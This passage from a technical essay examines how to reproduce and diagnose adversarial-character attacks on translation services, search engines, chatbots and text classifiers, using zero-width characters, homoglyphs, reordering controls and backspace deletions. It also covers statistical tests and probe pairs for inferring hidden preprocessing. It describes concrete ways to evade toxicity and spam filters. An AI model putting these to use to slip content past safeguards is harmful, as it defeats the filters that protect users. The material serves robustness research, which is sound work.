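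$$y = D(M(T(N(C(x)))))$$

$C$ runs on the researcher's computer, so a fault in it lies outside the service. For example, if a browser replaces a zero-width space with an ordinary space, the output is the same as the imaginary service B's, but the vendor has nothing to repair.

The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. If the browser deletes the character, the service receives the clean sentence and translates it correctly, and the researcher may report that the service withstands the attack. Boucher, Pajola and colleagues tested Grammarly, a writing tool with a plagiarism checker, by pasting 50 altered quotations into its web page by hand, because the checker had no API. Grammarly recognised none of them as plagiarised. But the team couldn't test deletion attacks, which hide added letters with backspaces, because the browser carried out the backspaces before the text reached Grammarly.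 Someone who hadn't noticed this would have concluded that Grammarly handles deletions well.

Copying an attack from a PDF can also change it. Boucher invites readers of his thesis to copy the "Bad Characters" chapter title from the PDF and check it for invisible characters, but warns that some PDF viewers remove them. Apple's Preview 11.0 kept them in his tests. A printed example such as ba⟨U+200B⟩nk contains no zero-width space, so a reader who copies it into a translator sends the eight visible characters that represent the space instead of the space itself.

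Counting code points and bytes catches most of these errors. For the example sentence, the counts are:

| State of the zero-width space in "bank" | Code points | Bytes in UTF-8 |
|---|---|---|
| Still there | 24 | 26 |
| Removed | 23 | 23 |
| Replaced with an ordinary space | 24 | 24 |
| Copied as the printed notation ⟨U+200B⟩ | 31 | 35 |

The record needs the full list of code points because some changes don't affect the counts. For example, the zero-width non-joiner and the zero-width space each take three bytes, so swapping one for the other leaves both counts the same.

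Boucher and colleagues offer a web tool that checks a pasted string for hidden characters. If the tool finds none, the clipboard may have removed them before the tool received the string. A program that reads the saved file directly avoids this problem. To check what the service received, the researcher can compare the file with the request, which most browsers show in their developer tools. A script that calls an API can log its own requests.

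If the request differs from the file, sending the original bytes from a script is a good next test. A correct translation would suggest that the browser caused the error, but wouldn't prove it, because the vendor may use different preprocessing or a different model for its API.

### The search query two years later

Boucher, Pajola and colleagues' 2023 tests included the zero-width joiner, so they bear on whether the failure with "The meaning of life" still occurred. The team ran two relevant experiments on each commercial search engine. In the first, they searched for ordinary article titles among web pages that had an invisible character between every two neighbouring characters, and counted how often the right page was missing from the first page of results. In the second, they inserted characters at random places in 100 questions and searched the open web. They measured the share of the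 original results that disappeared:

$$M_d = 1 - \frac{|S(x) \cap S(x')|}{|S(x)|}$$

Here $S(x)$ is the set of results for the original question and $S(x')$ is the set for the altered one. A value of 0 means every original result still appears, and 1 means none does.

| Character | Google: altered pages missed | Google: results lost with nine characters | Bing: altered pages missed | Bing: results lost with nine characters |
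|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joiner, U+200D | 2% | 2% | 100% | 86% |
| Non-joiner, U+200C | 1% | 21% | 100% | 61% |
| Space, U+200B | 100% | 68% | 100% | 87% |

The joiner barely affected Google in either experiment. The team concluded that Google had protection against joiners and non-joiners, though the 21% loss for non-joiners in questions fits that conclusion less well. Random variation is unlikely to explain that loss, because it would probably have affected the joiner queries too, and they lost only 2%.

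Google may have fixed the problem after the researchers reported it, but we can't tell from the 2023 tests because they didn't repeat the original query. They used Google's search API, whereas the original search was probably typed or pasted into the ordinary search page. They also inserted at most nine characters into the questions for the open web, rather than 250.

The number of joiners matters because "The meaning of life" has only 19 characters. With 250 joiners it has 269 code points and 769 bytes. If the search page puts the query into the web address, each joiner becomes nine characters, which adds 2,250 in total. Google could have handled a few joiners correctly in 2021 and still returned nothing because the query was too long. Queries with one, nine and fifty joiners, run on the same day as the original, would have tested this. Without them, the 2023 result could reflect a new normalisation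 rule or an old one that the long query didn't trigger.

### Why a repeat can fail

Even if the repeat uses the right bytes and the same interface, an attack that once worked may not work again. One possible reason is that the first success was partly luck. Suppose a service varies from run to run and mistranslates any altered version of a sentence 30% of the time. A researcher tries five versions of each sentence and keeps one that failed, if there is one. The chance of finding at least one failure is

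$$1 - 0.7^5 \approx 0.83$$

so the researcher will report a successful attack on about 17 of 20 sentences. When they run the saved versions again, only about 6 of 20 will fail. The service hasn't changed at all. The first count was too high because the researcher selected inputs that had just failed.

The remedy is to freeze the inputs when the search ends and rerun them all on the same day. Later repeats should be compared with this second count. Luck probably played a smaller role in the *Bad Characters* results. Boucher reports that when he made examples by hand, the first or second random version usually worked, particularly against classifiers.

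The amount of searching also affects comparisons between papers. For their *SoK*, Suya and colleagues surveyed 164 attacks on image classifiers and found very different assumptions about what an attacker could do. They sorted these assumptions into four groups: whether the attacker can send queries and learn from the results, how much detail the interface returns, how good the attacker's own data is, and how much of it the attacker has. Some papers reported that a new attack was better than an older one after giving the new attack more of these resources. When Suya and colleagues gave one such older attack access to stand-in models, the new attack's claimed advantage disappeared.

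Suya and colleagues found a similar problem with computing time. Researchers often let two attacks run for the same number of steps, although one may need far less time per step. When both had equal time instead, some attacks completed more steps and succeeded more often. These results are for images, but the same problem can arise when repeating a test on a translator. If the first team tried a thousand versions of each sentence and the second tries fifty, a lower success rate is weak evidence about the service. Repeating the test with the saved inputs avoids this problem, but a new search needs the same query limit as the original.

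A service can also give different outputs for the same input. Some language models choose words partly at random, and a vendor may send requests to servers that run different versions. This variation makes small effects harder to interpret. In the 2023 chatbot tests, adding zero-width characters to a question made Bing's chatbot lose between 18% and 27% of the web sources it had cited for the unaltered question. Reordering the text made it lose all of them. Ordinary variation is unlikely to explain the complete loss, but it could explain part of the 18%.

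Boucher, Pajola and colleagues report these figures relative to an unaltered control. This corrects for variation between answers only if the control was a second run of the unaltered question. If they compared the first answer with itself, the control would show no loss even for a chatbot that cites new sources every time.

Finally, the vendor may have changed the system. Boucher writes that almost nothing had changed more than two years after the researchers notified the companies. The exception was Google Translate, which seemed to have become robust to invisible characters and homoglyphs, though not to the control characters that reorder text. He describes this as an update to the model, but it could equally have been a new normalisation rule that deletes invisible characters and maps lookalikes to ordinary letters, since such a rule would leave reordered text as it was. He gives no sentence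 counts or test dates for this observation, so it is weaker evidence than the original experiment.

The time between two tests can therefore matter a great deal. Spam filters are an extreme case, since their operators update the rules often.

### Twenty sentences, a month apart

A hypothetical example shows how much a small repeat test can establish. A researcher has 20 altered sentences, the same number Boucher and colleagues used for each commercial translator. After the search, the researcher runs these fixed inputs once, and the service mistranslates 14. A month later, it mistranslates 9 of the same 20, so the failure rate has dropped from 70% to 45%.

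With so few sentences, both rates are uncertain. The Wilson interval gives a plausible range for the true rate, given an observed rate $\hat p$ in $n$ trials:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

For a 95% interval, $z$ is 1.96. The first month's range is about 48% to 85%, and the second month's is about 26% to 66%. These ranges describe how the attack might do on other sentences of the same kind. They overlap, but that doesn't settle whether the service changed, because the researcher tested the same sentences both times. A better comparison looks at what happened to each sentence:

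| | Wrong a month later | Right a month later |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong at first | 8 | 6 |
| Right at first | 1 | 5 |

Thirteen sentences had the same outcome both times, so they provide no evidence of a change in either direction. Of the other seven, six stopped failing and one started. If the service hadn't changed and the differences were random, each of the seven would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as six to one is

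$$p = 2 \cdot \frac{\binom{7}{0} + \binom{7}{1}}{2^7} = 2 \cdot \frac{1 + 7}{128} = 0.125$$

The factor of 2 accounts for the opposite split, six new failures and one recovery, which would have been just as surprising. This is the exact version of McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results. An unchanged service would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in eight, so the drop from 14 to 9 is only weak evidence of a change.

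It isn't evidence that the service stayed the same, either, because twenty sentences are too few to tell. If the researcher had tested 40 and found the same proportions, 12 sentences would have stopped failing and 2 would have started. The same calculation then gives $p \approx 0.013$, which is much harder to explain by random variation.

The calculation assumes that the researcher got the first count of 14 by running the fixed inputs again after the search. If they had counted failures during the search, luck would have inflated that count. More sentences would then stop failing than start, even if the service hadn't changed, and selecting sentences because they failed could by itself produce a small $p$.

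### Testing for an unannounced change

The researcher can detect a change in the service more directly by comparing its translations of the unchanged sentences over time, because the service can change without making mistakes. Suppose the researcher sent "The bank opens at nine." ten times in the first month and always got "La banque ouvre à neuf heures." A month later, six of ten runs give "La banque ouvre à 9 heures." Both translations are correct, so counting errors would miss the difference.

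If nothing had changed, the six outputs with the digit would be equally likely to fall on any six of the 20 runs. There are 38,760 ways to choose six runs from 20. All six fall in the second month in 210 of them, and in the first month in another 210. The chance that all six fall in the same month is therefore 420 out of 38,760, or about 0.011. Repeated runs of one harmless sentence have given stronger evidence of a change than single runs of 20 attacks.

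Comparing repeated runs only works if the runs are independent. A vendor may store recent translations and return the stored copy when the same sentence arrives again, so ten requests in one minute may amount to a single run. Spreading the requests over several days helps. The researcher also has to choose the sentences beforehand, because among a hundred sentences, at least one will probably show a statistically significant difference by chance.

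Long translations may never come out the same twice, even from an unchanged service. The researcher can then measure how similar the outputs are, for example with chrF, and follow these steps:

1. Calculate the average similarity between outputs from the same month, and between outputs from different months.
2. Subtract the second average from the first. A large difference suggests a change.
3. Shuffle the month labels at random and calculate the difference again, several thousand times.
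4. Count how often the shuffled labels give a difference at least as large as the real one. That share is the $p$ value.

Model equality testing uses the same kind of comparison to check which model an API runs. The tester sends the same prompts to the API and to a reference copy of the model, then tests whether the two sets of outputs could come from the same source. An auditor can use this to look for model substitution, where a vendor advertises one model and serves a cheaper or compressed one. The method needs a copy of the advertised model, so it suits audits of companies that host open models. Nobody outside Google has a copy of the model behind Google Translate, so the only reference available is the service's own earlier output, which a researcher can't collect later if they didn't save it at the time.

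The choice of sentences limits what these tests can find. If an update affects one sentence in twenty, a random set of 20 sentences has about a 64% chance of including an affected one, and a set of 50 has about a 92% chance. A new rule for zero-width characters wouldn't affect ordinary sentences, so the researcher should repeat the altered sentences as well.

Comparing the results for the clean and altered sentences can narrow down the cause. If the clean sentences get the same translations as before, and the altered ones now get exactly those translations too, the most likely explanation is a new normalisation rule, because a new model would probably have changed some of the clean sentences' translations. If the clean sentences' translations have also changed, the vendor has probably replaced the model or the postprocessing, and may have added a normalisation rule in the same update.

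## Testing what the hidden preprocessing does

A researcher can learn about a service's normalisation without waiting for an update. If the service translates ba⟨U+200B⟩nk exactly as it translates "bank", it may be deleting the zero-width space. The researcher can test this guess with a probe pair, two inputs that the guessed rule would turn into the same text. Here the pair is "The ba⟨U+200B⟩nk opens at nine." and "The bank opens at nine."

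Call the two inputs $x$ and $x'$. If the guess is right, the tokenizer, the model and the postprocessing do the same work both times:

$$N(x) = N(x') \;\Rightarrow\; D(M(T(N(x)))) = D(M(T(N(x'))))$$

If a service always gives the same output for the same input, different outputs therefore refute the rule. Equal outputs only support it, because a model can translate two different texts the same way. For example, a good translator that received the zero-width space might still write "La banque ouvre à neuf heures."

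Even a refutation depends on some conditions. The service must return the same output each time it receives the same input, or the researcher must repeat each input often enough to allow for the variation. Both texts must reach the service unchanged. No step after normalisation may use the original text. For example, a service that detects the language from the raw characters could send the two sentences to different models even though $N$ makes them identical.

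### Probe pairs for common rules

The Unicode Consortium defines four normalisation forms, and two are good first guesses. NFC, the composed form, merges character sequences that the Unicode standard defines as equivalent, such as the two ways of writing é. NFKC, the compatibility form, also merges characters that differ in appearance or use, such as the single character ﬁ and the letters f and i, or a superscript ⁵ and an ordinary 5.

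| Guessed rule | Probe pair | Other reasons for equal outputs |
|---|---|---|
| NFC | "café" with U+00E9, and with e followed by U+0301 | The service uses another Unicode form, or the model knows both spellings |
| NFKC | "ﬁne" with U+FB01, and "fine" | The model has learned what the joined letters mean |
| Delete U+200B | ba⟨U+200B⟩nk, and "bank" | The model ignores the character |
| Replace U+200B with a space | ba⟨U+200B⟩nk, and "ba nk" | The model reads the character as a space |

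The NFC pair mainly tests whether a service treats the two spellings of é as equal, as the Unicode Consortium says programs always should. A service that translates them differently has skipped this step. Equal outputs provide little information, because all four Unicode normalization forms merge the two spellings.

The NFKC pair in the table is also weak, because "ﬁne" and "fine" mean the same thing and a good model would translate them alike even without NFKC. A better pair is two sentences that differ in meaning but become identical under NFKC, such as "The answer is 2⁵." (which refers to 32) and "The answer is 25." A model that received the superscript would probably keep it, so if the service writes 25 for both sentences, it has most likely applied NFKC or something similar. The 25 in the first translation is then also an error that preprocessing caused.

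NFKC is worth testing early because SentencePiece, Google's widely used open-source tokenizer, applies it by default, according to a reply in *Unicode normalization type*, a thread on the forum of the translation toolkit OpenNMT. A commercial service may use different settings or another tokenizer.

Deleting an invisible character is easy to confuse with replacing it, and an engineer could switch from one to the other by editing a single line. Debian's *normalization.md*, a copy of SentencePiece's documentation, describes custom rules as a list in which each line maps one sequence of characters to another. Leaving the second sequence empty deletes the first. Hugging Face's *Normalizers*, the manual for a set of open-source text-cleaning tools, describes one normaliser as used in Google's neural translation pipeline. The manual says this normaliser removes control characters, but its example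 turns a control character between "Hello" and "World" into a space. Anyone can run that code to see which characters it deletes and which it replaces, but a closed service can be tested only through its outputs.

The position of the character matters when telling the two rules apart:

| Text sent | If the service deletes U+200B | If it replaces U+200B with a space |
|---|---|---|
| The ba⟨U+200B⟩nk opens at nine. | The bank opens at nine. | The ba nk opens at nine. |
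| The bank⟨U+200B⟩opens at nine. | The bankopens at nine. | The bank opens at nine. |
| The bank⟨U+200B⟩ opens at nine. | The bank opens at nine. | The bank opens at nine, with two spaces after "bank" |

Deletion repairs the sentence in the first row and damages it in the second, while replacement does the opposite. The third row is nearly useless for telling the two rules apart, because many systems reduce two spaces to one, and both rules then produce the clean sentence. A researcher who put the character only next to spaces could therefore send many sentences without learning which rule the service uses.

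Boucher and colleagues mention that the software around a model may copy unknown words from the input to the output. This copying happens after normalisation, so testing for it requires a different kind of input pair. The researcher can send "The inscription begins with" followed by a sign from Linear B, an ancient script that few translation models cover, and then send the same sentence with a different sign.

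If each sign appears in its own translation, some part of the system preserved its identity. A model with a single unknown token can't do that alone, because it receives the same token numbers for both sentences. Either the tokenizer can represent the signs, for example as bytes, or later software copied them from the original text. If software copied them, the service breaks the condition that nothing after normalisation uses the original text, and the researcher has to be more careful with every other probe pair. If neither translation contains its sign, any component could have dropped it.

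### Character and token counts

Some services return a count along with the translation. An API that charges by the character may report how many characters it counted, and one built on a language model may report how many tokens it processed.

The character count mostly tests whether the text reached the service intact. The altered bank sentence has 24 code points. A vendor that charges for what the customer sent will probably count before normalisation, so a count of 24 shows that nothing deleted the character on the way, but not what the service did with it afterwards. If the researcher's log shows that the request contained 24, a count of 23 would be more informative, because the vendor must have removed a character before counting.

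A token count comes from a later step and can reveal more. Suppose the researcher adds ten zero-width spaces after the full stop, where they can't split a word, and compares the count with that of the clean sentence:

| Treatment of the ten characters | Expected change in the token count |
|---|---|
| The service deletes them | 0 |
| It replaces them with spaces and trims spaces at the end | 0 |
| Each becomes one unknown token | +10 |
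| Each becomes three byte tokens | +30 |

Real tokenizers may merge neighbouring units, so the increase may fall between these values. The first two treatments give the same count here, but inserting one character inside a word can distinguish them. If "bank" takes one token and "ba nk" takes two, the count should be one if the system deletes the character and two if it replaces it with a space.

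Unlike a translation, a token count doesn't depend on how well the model handles odd input, so it is the best evidence most outsiders will get about the text after normalisation. But the vendor may calculate the reported count with separate billing software that cleans the text differently.

### Ten sentences and a likelihood ratio

Real services vary a little, so their outputs will rarely agree every time or never. A researcher can then use a likelihood ratio to measure how strongly the results favour one rule over another. This is the probability of the results under one rule divided by their probability under the other.

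In a constructed example, the researcher puts a zero-width space inside one word of each of ten sentences. A second version of each sentence has an ordinary space there instead. The service translates the two versions identically in nine of the ten cases.

If normalisation replaces the character with a space, the service processes the same text both times. The example assumes a match rate of 0.95 instead of 1, because the service occasionally words the same sentence differently. If normalisation deletes the character, the service is comparing the clean sentence with one that has a stray space. The example assumes that those translations match with probability 0.10, since the model sometimes ignores the space. The ratio is

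$$\frac{0.95^9 \times 0.05}{0.10^9 \times 0.90} \approx 35{,}000{,}000$$

Both probabilities include a factor of ten because the odd sentence could have been any of the ten, so the factor cancels in their ratio. The results are about 35 million times as probable under replacement as under deletion.

The researcher can estimate both rates instead of assuming them. Sending the ordinary-space version twice shows how often the service returns the same output for the same input. Comparing that output with the output for the clean sentence shows how often a stray space makes no difference. The ratio depends heavily on this second rate. If the model is good at ignoring stray spaces and the rate is 0.50, the same nine matches give a ratio of only about 32.

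Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that the ten sentences are independent. If all ten contain "bank" split in the same place, they come close to repeating one observation ten times. The researcher should use different words and split them at different points.

An error that affects every sentence can weaken the test even more. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the browser replaced all ten zero-width spaces with ordinary ones before sending them. The service would then have received identical pairs, and nine matches would be as likely under deletion as under replacement. The results are therefore at least 1% as likely under deletion as under replacement, so the ratio in favor of replacement can't exceed 100, however many sentences the researcher adds. Checking the request that the browser sent helps more than testing another ten sentences.

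### A rule or a learned habit

Even a sound ratio of 35 million compares only the two explanations used to calculate it. A third possibility is that normalisation leaves the character unchanged and the model has learned to treat it as a space. This explanation predicts the same matches at the same rate as replacement, so the ratio between it and replacement is 1.

A model could plausibly learn this from languages such as Khmer, where the character separates words as a space does in English. The vendor would still need to know which explanation is right, because if the model learned the behavior, an engineer looking for a replacement rule would not find one.

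Varying the context helps somewhat, because a simple rule treats the character the same way in long and short words, names, numbers and capitals, while a learned habit may be weaker in contexts that were rare in training. Suppose a rule would give a match rate of 0.95 in every context, and a habit would average 0.85. Nine matches in ten sentences would then give a likelihood ratio of rule to habit of about 0.9, which is practically no evidence. With 190 matches in 200 varied sentences, the ratio would be about 25,000 in favour of the rule.

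Testers can make similar comparisons across languages and model versions. If the character acts as a space in translations from English, Finnish and Swahili, shared preprocessing is a simple explanation. If the API also offers an older model and both models behave alike, that too suggests the cause is software outside the models. But the models could still be the cause, because one model may serve all three languages and the vendor may have trained both versions on much the same text.

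A less common character can make a sharper test. U+2060, the word joiner, is also invisible, but it prevents a line break where it appears. A model that had learned from ordinary use would be unlikely to treat it as a space, while a crude rule that replaces every invisible formatting character with a space would replace this one too. If the service treats U+2060 as a space, such a rule becomes more likely. If it doesn't, the vendor may still have written a rule for U+200B alone.

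These tests are all indirect because they show only which inputs the system treats alike. A large enough model could learn to treat inputs as uniformly as a preprocessing rule does. Proving which component is responsible would require repairing one component and leaving the others unchanged, which an outsider can't do to a closed service.

### How "paypal" became "папа"

In the best-known example in *Bad Characters*, Boucher and colleagues translated "PayPal" from English to Russian. The ordinary spelling came out as "PayPal", but the spelling with a Cyrillic а came out as "папа" (father). The word has two a's, and their description fits a change to either or both, so anyone repeating the test would first have to determine which were changed.

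The two inputs are a probe pair for a rule that replaces lookalike characters with the usual letter. Because the outputs differed, Google Translate apparently wasn't applying such a rule to this letter at the time. The example doesn't support a stronger conclusion, and even this one assumes that no other component used the original characters.

The cause of the particular wrong word is less clear. Boucher and colleagues made their remark about copied words right after this example. Another candidate is a wrong subword, one of the effects that *Fact-Saboteurs* describes. The service might also have noticed the Cyrillic letter and treated the word as Russian. The following table is reasoning about what each explanation would predict, not a set of measurements:

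| | Copying of unknown text | Odd subword splitting | Script detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected output for the altered word | "Paypal" with its odd letter, or that letter alone | A wrong word based on a fragment | A Russian word, or the input in Russian letters |
| Does "папа" fit? | Poorly, because the input contained no Cyrillic п | Yes, if the model read the start of the word as "pa" | Yes, if the service then looked for a similar Russian word |
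| Cyrillic у in place of the y, both a's Latin | Again a copy with its odd letter | Probably a different error, because the word splits elsewhere | Again a Russian reading |
| A Greek α in place of the Latin a | A copy with the Greek letter | Another wrong word, perhaps the same one | No Russian reading |
| The altered word in a long English sentence | Still a copy | Still an error, unless the context helps | No error, if the service judges the whole sentence |

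Copying alone is the weakest of the three explanations, because the letter п appears twice in the output and never in the input, so some component must have produced it. Splitting looks more promising, because "pa" is an informal English word for father. The researcher could send "pa" and "pa ypal" in ordinary Latin letters to see whether the service returns "папа". If it does, the fragment could explain the error, although the service might have produced the same word in another way.

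Script detection is harder to assess. Boucher and colleagues chose English as the source language, which makes a wrong guess by automatic language detection less likely, but a service could still check the script of each word. Several of these possible causes may also have acted together, and the table leaves out others, such as a spelling corrector that changed the word before translation.

The rows about the Cyrillic у and the Greek α would have been the most useful to test in 2021, because splitting and script detection predict different results there. Testing them would have taken only two more queries. Google Translate now seems to handle such lookalikes, so a repeat would test a different system.

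### Attacks on images

The clearest measurements of how preprocessing affects attacks come from image recognition, where researchers can put a known preprocessing step in front of a known model. Image classifiers usually take pictures of a fixed size, so most systems resize or crop each picture first.

Preprocessing can be the whole cause of an error, as in service B. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) describes attacks that hide one picture inside another, so that the hidden one appears only after resizing. The attacker needs no access to the model. An error can also come from the resizing and the model together. In *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2022) built an attack that used weaknesses in both and got past most defences that protected only the resizing step.

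Preprocessing can also stop an attack. Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, ran several existing attacks on an open image classifier, ResNet-18, with and without a preprocessing step in front of it. The attacks could see only the label that came back. Sitawarin and colleagues measured how far each attack had to change a picture before the label changed, combining the changes to all pixels into one distance. A smaller distance means a more effective attack. For one attack, HopSkipJump, the average distances were:

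| Preprocessing | Attack ignores the preprocessing | Attack allows for it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | – |
| Crop from 256 to 224 pixels | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Resize from 1,024 to 224 pixels, keeping one pixel per block | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Resize from 1,024 to 224 pixels, blending neighbouring pixels | 25.5 | 6.0 |

The model was the same in every row. Blending neighbouring pixels made the ordinary attack about seven times weaker, and accounting for the blending restored most of its strength. Cropping weakened the attack because some of its changes were to border pixels that the crop removed. The expected loss is $256/224 - 1$, or about 14%, and the measured loss across the attacks was 8% to 16%.

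An attacker has to identify the preprocessing before taking it into account. Sitawarin and colleagues used the same logic as probe pairs. They guessed a preprocessing step, altered a picture so that this step would produce the same result as for the original, and checked whether the label stayed the same. Most pictures keep their label after a small change, so an unchanged label is usually weak evidence that the guess is right. Their main improvement was to make this evidence stronger by searching for two pictures that differed by the smallest possible step in a single pixel but received different labels. The search took about 40 queries.

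Almost any further change that reaches the model is likely to alter at least one of those two labels. If the guess is right, the change never reaches the model, so both labels must stay the same. If the guess is wrong but the labels still don't change, the researcher can try another change. If a wrong guess alters a label half the time, the probability that seven trials all leave the labels unchanged is $0.5^7$, or about 0.8%, which is below the 1% limit that Sitawarin and colleagues set.

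They tried the method on image classifiers that other people had published on Hugging Face's site, with ten randomly chosen models for each experiment:

| What the researchers had to find | Average number of queries |
|---|---|
| Any resize between 200 and 800 pixels | 632 |
| A resize from a short list of typical ones | 48.7 |
| Any central crop | 52.0 |
| Any JPEG compression with a quality from 50 to 100 | 70.0 |

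Using a short list of candidates saved more than 90% of the queries for resizing. Finding the crop size took few queries because Sitawarin and colleagues could halve the range of possible sizes with each test. All these counts hold only if the right answer is among the candidates. Most of the models came with a published description of their preprocessing, so they could check the results against it.

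These figures are from 2022, but newer studies with other models report similar effects. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023) noted that many researchers had fed their altered pictures directly to the target model, skipping its usual preprocessing. The attacks looked less effective when each model's preprocessing was restored.

In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, Croft, Du and colleagues (2025) tested systems that find a face, crop the picture to it and compare it with known faces. They used 3,000 photographs of 300 people and kept the recognition model the same. When the attack and the system used the same software to find the face, almost every altered photograph prevented a match. When they used different software, the attack's success rate fell as low as 22%.

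The method of resizing, by contrast, hardly mattered in the same study, so a hidden preprocessing step isn't necessarily important. The difference between the crops also explained only part of the loss. In one comparison, their overlap accounted for about 15% of the variation in how much the attack weakened.

Compression can have an even larger effect. In *How stealthy is stealthy?*, Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) altered pictures of cats so that a classifier called them dogs, then saved them as JPEG files. They counted a picture as surviving if the classifier's confidence in "dog" fell by less than 0.05. Depending on the attack, between 1.33% and 18.67% of the pictures survived. They suggest that some attacks survived more often because their changes were coarser. The study covers one model and one pair of animals, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere.

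Guessing a rule and checking it works the same way for text, but the numbers don't carry over, because the sevenfold loss measures distances between pixels and the query counts depend on lists of picture sizes. JPEG compression weakens a small change to a picture by degrees, whereas a text rule removes an inserted U+200B completely if it covers that character and leaves it intact if it doesn't.

The search for sensitive inputs partly carries over to text. Text has no equivalent of the smallest change to a pixel, but some sentences have two plausible translations. In "We met at the bank.", "bank" could mean a financial institution or the side of a river. A researcher can look for versions of such a sentence in which a minor edit switches the French between "banque" and "rive". If adding a zero-width space to those versions never causes the switch, that is better evidence that the character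 didn't reach the model than unchanged output from a less sensitive sentence. A full translated sentence also gives the researcher more to compare than a single label does.

Altering an input can change how the system preprocesses it. In the study of faces, Croft and colleagues found that the alterations shifted the area that the software identified as the face, which weakened two of the three attacks even when the attacker knew exactly which software the system used. A Cyrillic letter could similarly change the preprocessing in a translator that chooses its rules by language or script. The researcher would then be testing two versions of $N$ with one probe pair.

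Learned behavior is also easier to rule out in image models. If changing the border pixels never affects a network's answer, even when the smallest change elsewhere would, a crop is by far the best explanation, because a network is unlikely to learn to ignore every border pixel exactly. A language model, however, might well learn to ignore one invisible character or read it as a space. Sitawarin and colleagues could resolve any doubt by checking the published description of the preprocessing, but a researcher testing a closed translation service has no such description.

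## Using an open model to find the faulty component

With an open model, a researcher can print the text after every step instead of inferring it from the output. This is enough to solve a puzzle in *Bad Characters*. Besides translators, Boucher and colleagues attacked four open models that classify text. Homoglyphs, reorderings and deletions worked on all four, but invisible characters had no effect on three of them:

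| Task | Open model | Effect of invisible characters | Strongest effect of any class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise toxic comments | IBM's toxicity classifier | None | Performance fell by up to 75% |
| Find names of people, places and organisations | BERT | None | Up to 90.2% of attacks succeeded |
| Recognise the emotion in a sentence | DistilBERT | None | Up to 79.2% of attacks succeeded |
| Decide whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it | RoBERTa | Harmful | Up to 80.0% of attacks succeeded |

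The last column can't be used to rank the models, because success was defined differently in each test. With RoBERTa, the attacker targeted each of the three possible answers, including the correct one, so about a third of the attacks would have succeeded without any change to the text. With the name finder, an attack succeeded if at least one token received the attacker's chosen label, so attacks that broke words into more tokens had more chances to succeed.

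The team suggested, but did not test, that either the models had learned to handle these characters in training or the tokenizer had ignored them. Anyone can decide between these explanations by reading the published code.

### What BERT's cleaning leaves of each change

IBM's classifier is a version of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. IBM started from the "uncased" English BERT, which ignores capitals, and trained it further with Hugging Face's BERT code, according to *Toxic Comment Classifier*, the model's page on IBM's Model Asset eXchange. DistilBERT is a smaller model trained to imitate BERT, and it uses the same kind of tokenizer.

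That tokenizer cleans the text before splitting it. Hugging Face's version removes any control characters and replaces all sorts of whitespace with an ordinary space, according to a comment in its source code on docs.rs, a documentation site for software in the Rust language.

The comment doesn't settle the puzzle, because "control character" has a narrow and a broad meaning. Unicode gives every character a category with a two-letter code. The narrow meaning covers only category Cc, which includes the backspace. The three zero-width characters in the attack belong to Cf, the format category, so a rule that removed only Cc characters would leave them in. But the function the comment refers to uses the broad meaning. It removes every character whose category begins with C, except tabs and line breaks, which it treats as whitespace. Hugging Face's Python tokenizer for BERT applies the same rule.

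BERT's tokenizer therefore removes a zero-width character without replacing it. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024), which tests the same four classes of change on GPT models that read source code, describes U+200C as "effectively a space character". It doesn't act as a space in BERT's tokenizer, because removing it joins the letters on either side.

The word "fool" shows what the cleaning does to each class:

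| Class | Stored text | After cleaning | Expected result | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters | fo⟨U+200B⟩ol | fool | No effect | No effect |
| Homoglyphs | f⟨U+043E⟩ol, with a Cyrillic о | The same, since U+043E is a letter | Odd word pieces or an unknown token | Attack works |
| Reorderings | folo, with control characters that make it display as "fool" | folo | A misspelt word | Attack works |
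| Deletions | fov⟨U+0008⟩ol, where U+0008 is a backspace | fovol | A misspelt word | Attack works |

The expected results match the measured ones in all four rows.

An example from *Bad Characters* shows how BERT's cleaning mishandles deletions. The sentence displays as "You are a coward and a fool." but contains five extra letters, each followed by a backspace. A toxicity model rated the ordinary sentence 96.8% toxic and the altered one 8.2%. BERT's cleaning would remove the backspaces without applying them, leaving "You akre aq Acoward and a fovJol." Neither "coward" nor "fool" remains as a word, so a low score is reasonable for the cleaned text.

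Reorderings get through for the same reason, since the tokenizer drops the direction controls without applying them. The *txtfp 0.2.1* library on docs.rs has the same gap. It strips format and direction characters before fingerprinting a text, so that texts that look the same get the same fingerprint. This works for zero-width characters, but if two texts look the same only because of direction controls, their letters are still in different orders after the controls are removed.

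The code also rules out training data as the explanation, at least for a model that always used this cleaning. Its training text went through the same steps, so no zero-width spaces reached the model and it couldn't have learned to handle them.

A developer can switch the cleaning off with one setting, so the conclusion for each model depends on its tokenizer settings. To check, a researcher can run the model's tokenizer on a sentence with and without U+200B and compare the token IDs. If the IDs are identical, the model can't treat the two sentences differently. The test takes seconds and doesn't need the model's weights.

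Invisible characters did harm the RoBERTa classifier, which has a different tokenizer that works on bytes. It keeps format characters, so a zero-width space (U+200B) reaches the model as byte tokens. In another published example, five zero-width spaces cut the model's confidence that two sentences contradicted each other from 99.8% to 0.3%. This failure probably came from the split words and unfamiliar byte sequences, not from unknown tokens.

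*Fact-Saboteurs* claims that invisible characters become unknown tokens or wrong subwords. This explanation also needs checking against the tokenizer, because the search for damaging changes used a BERT classifier. If that classifier used the standard cleaning, no invisible characters reached it, and the successful attacks must have relied on homoglyphs or on letters that were still in the wrong place after cleaning.

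The same check matters for spam detectors. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) reports that invisible characters and homoglyphs both remained intact when sent by text message and looked the same on Android and iOS. A detector that uses BERT's text cleaning would remove the invisible characters but leave the homoglyphs unchanged.

### Repairing one component at a time

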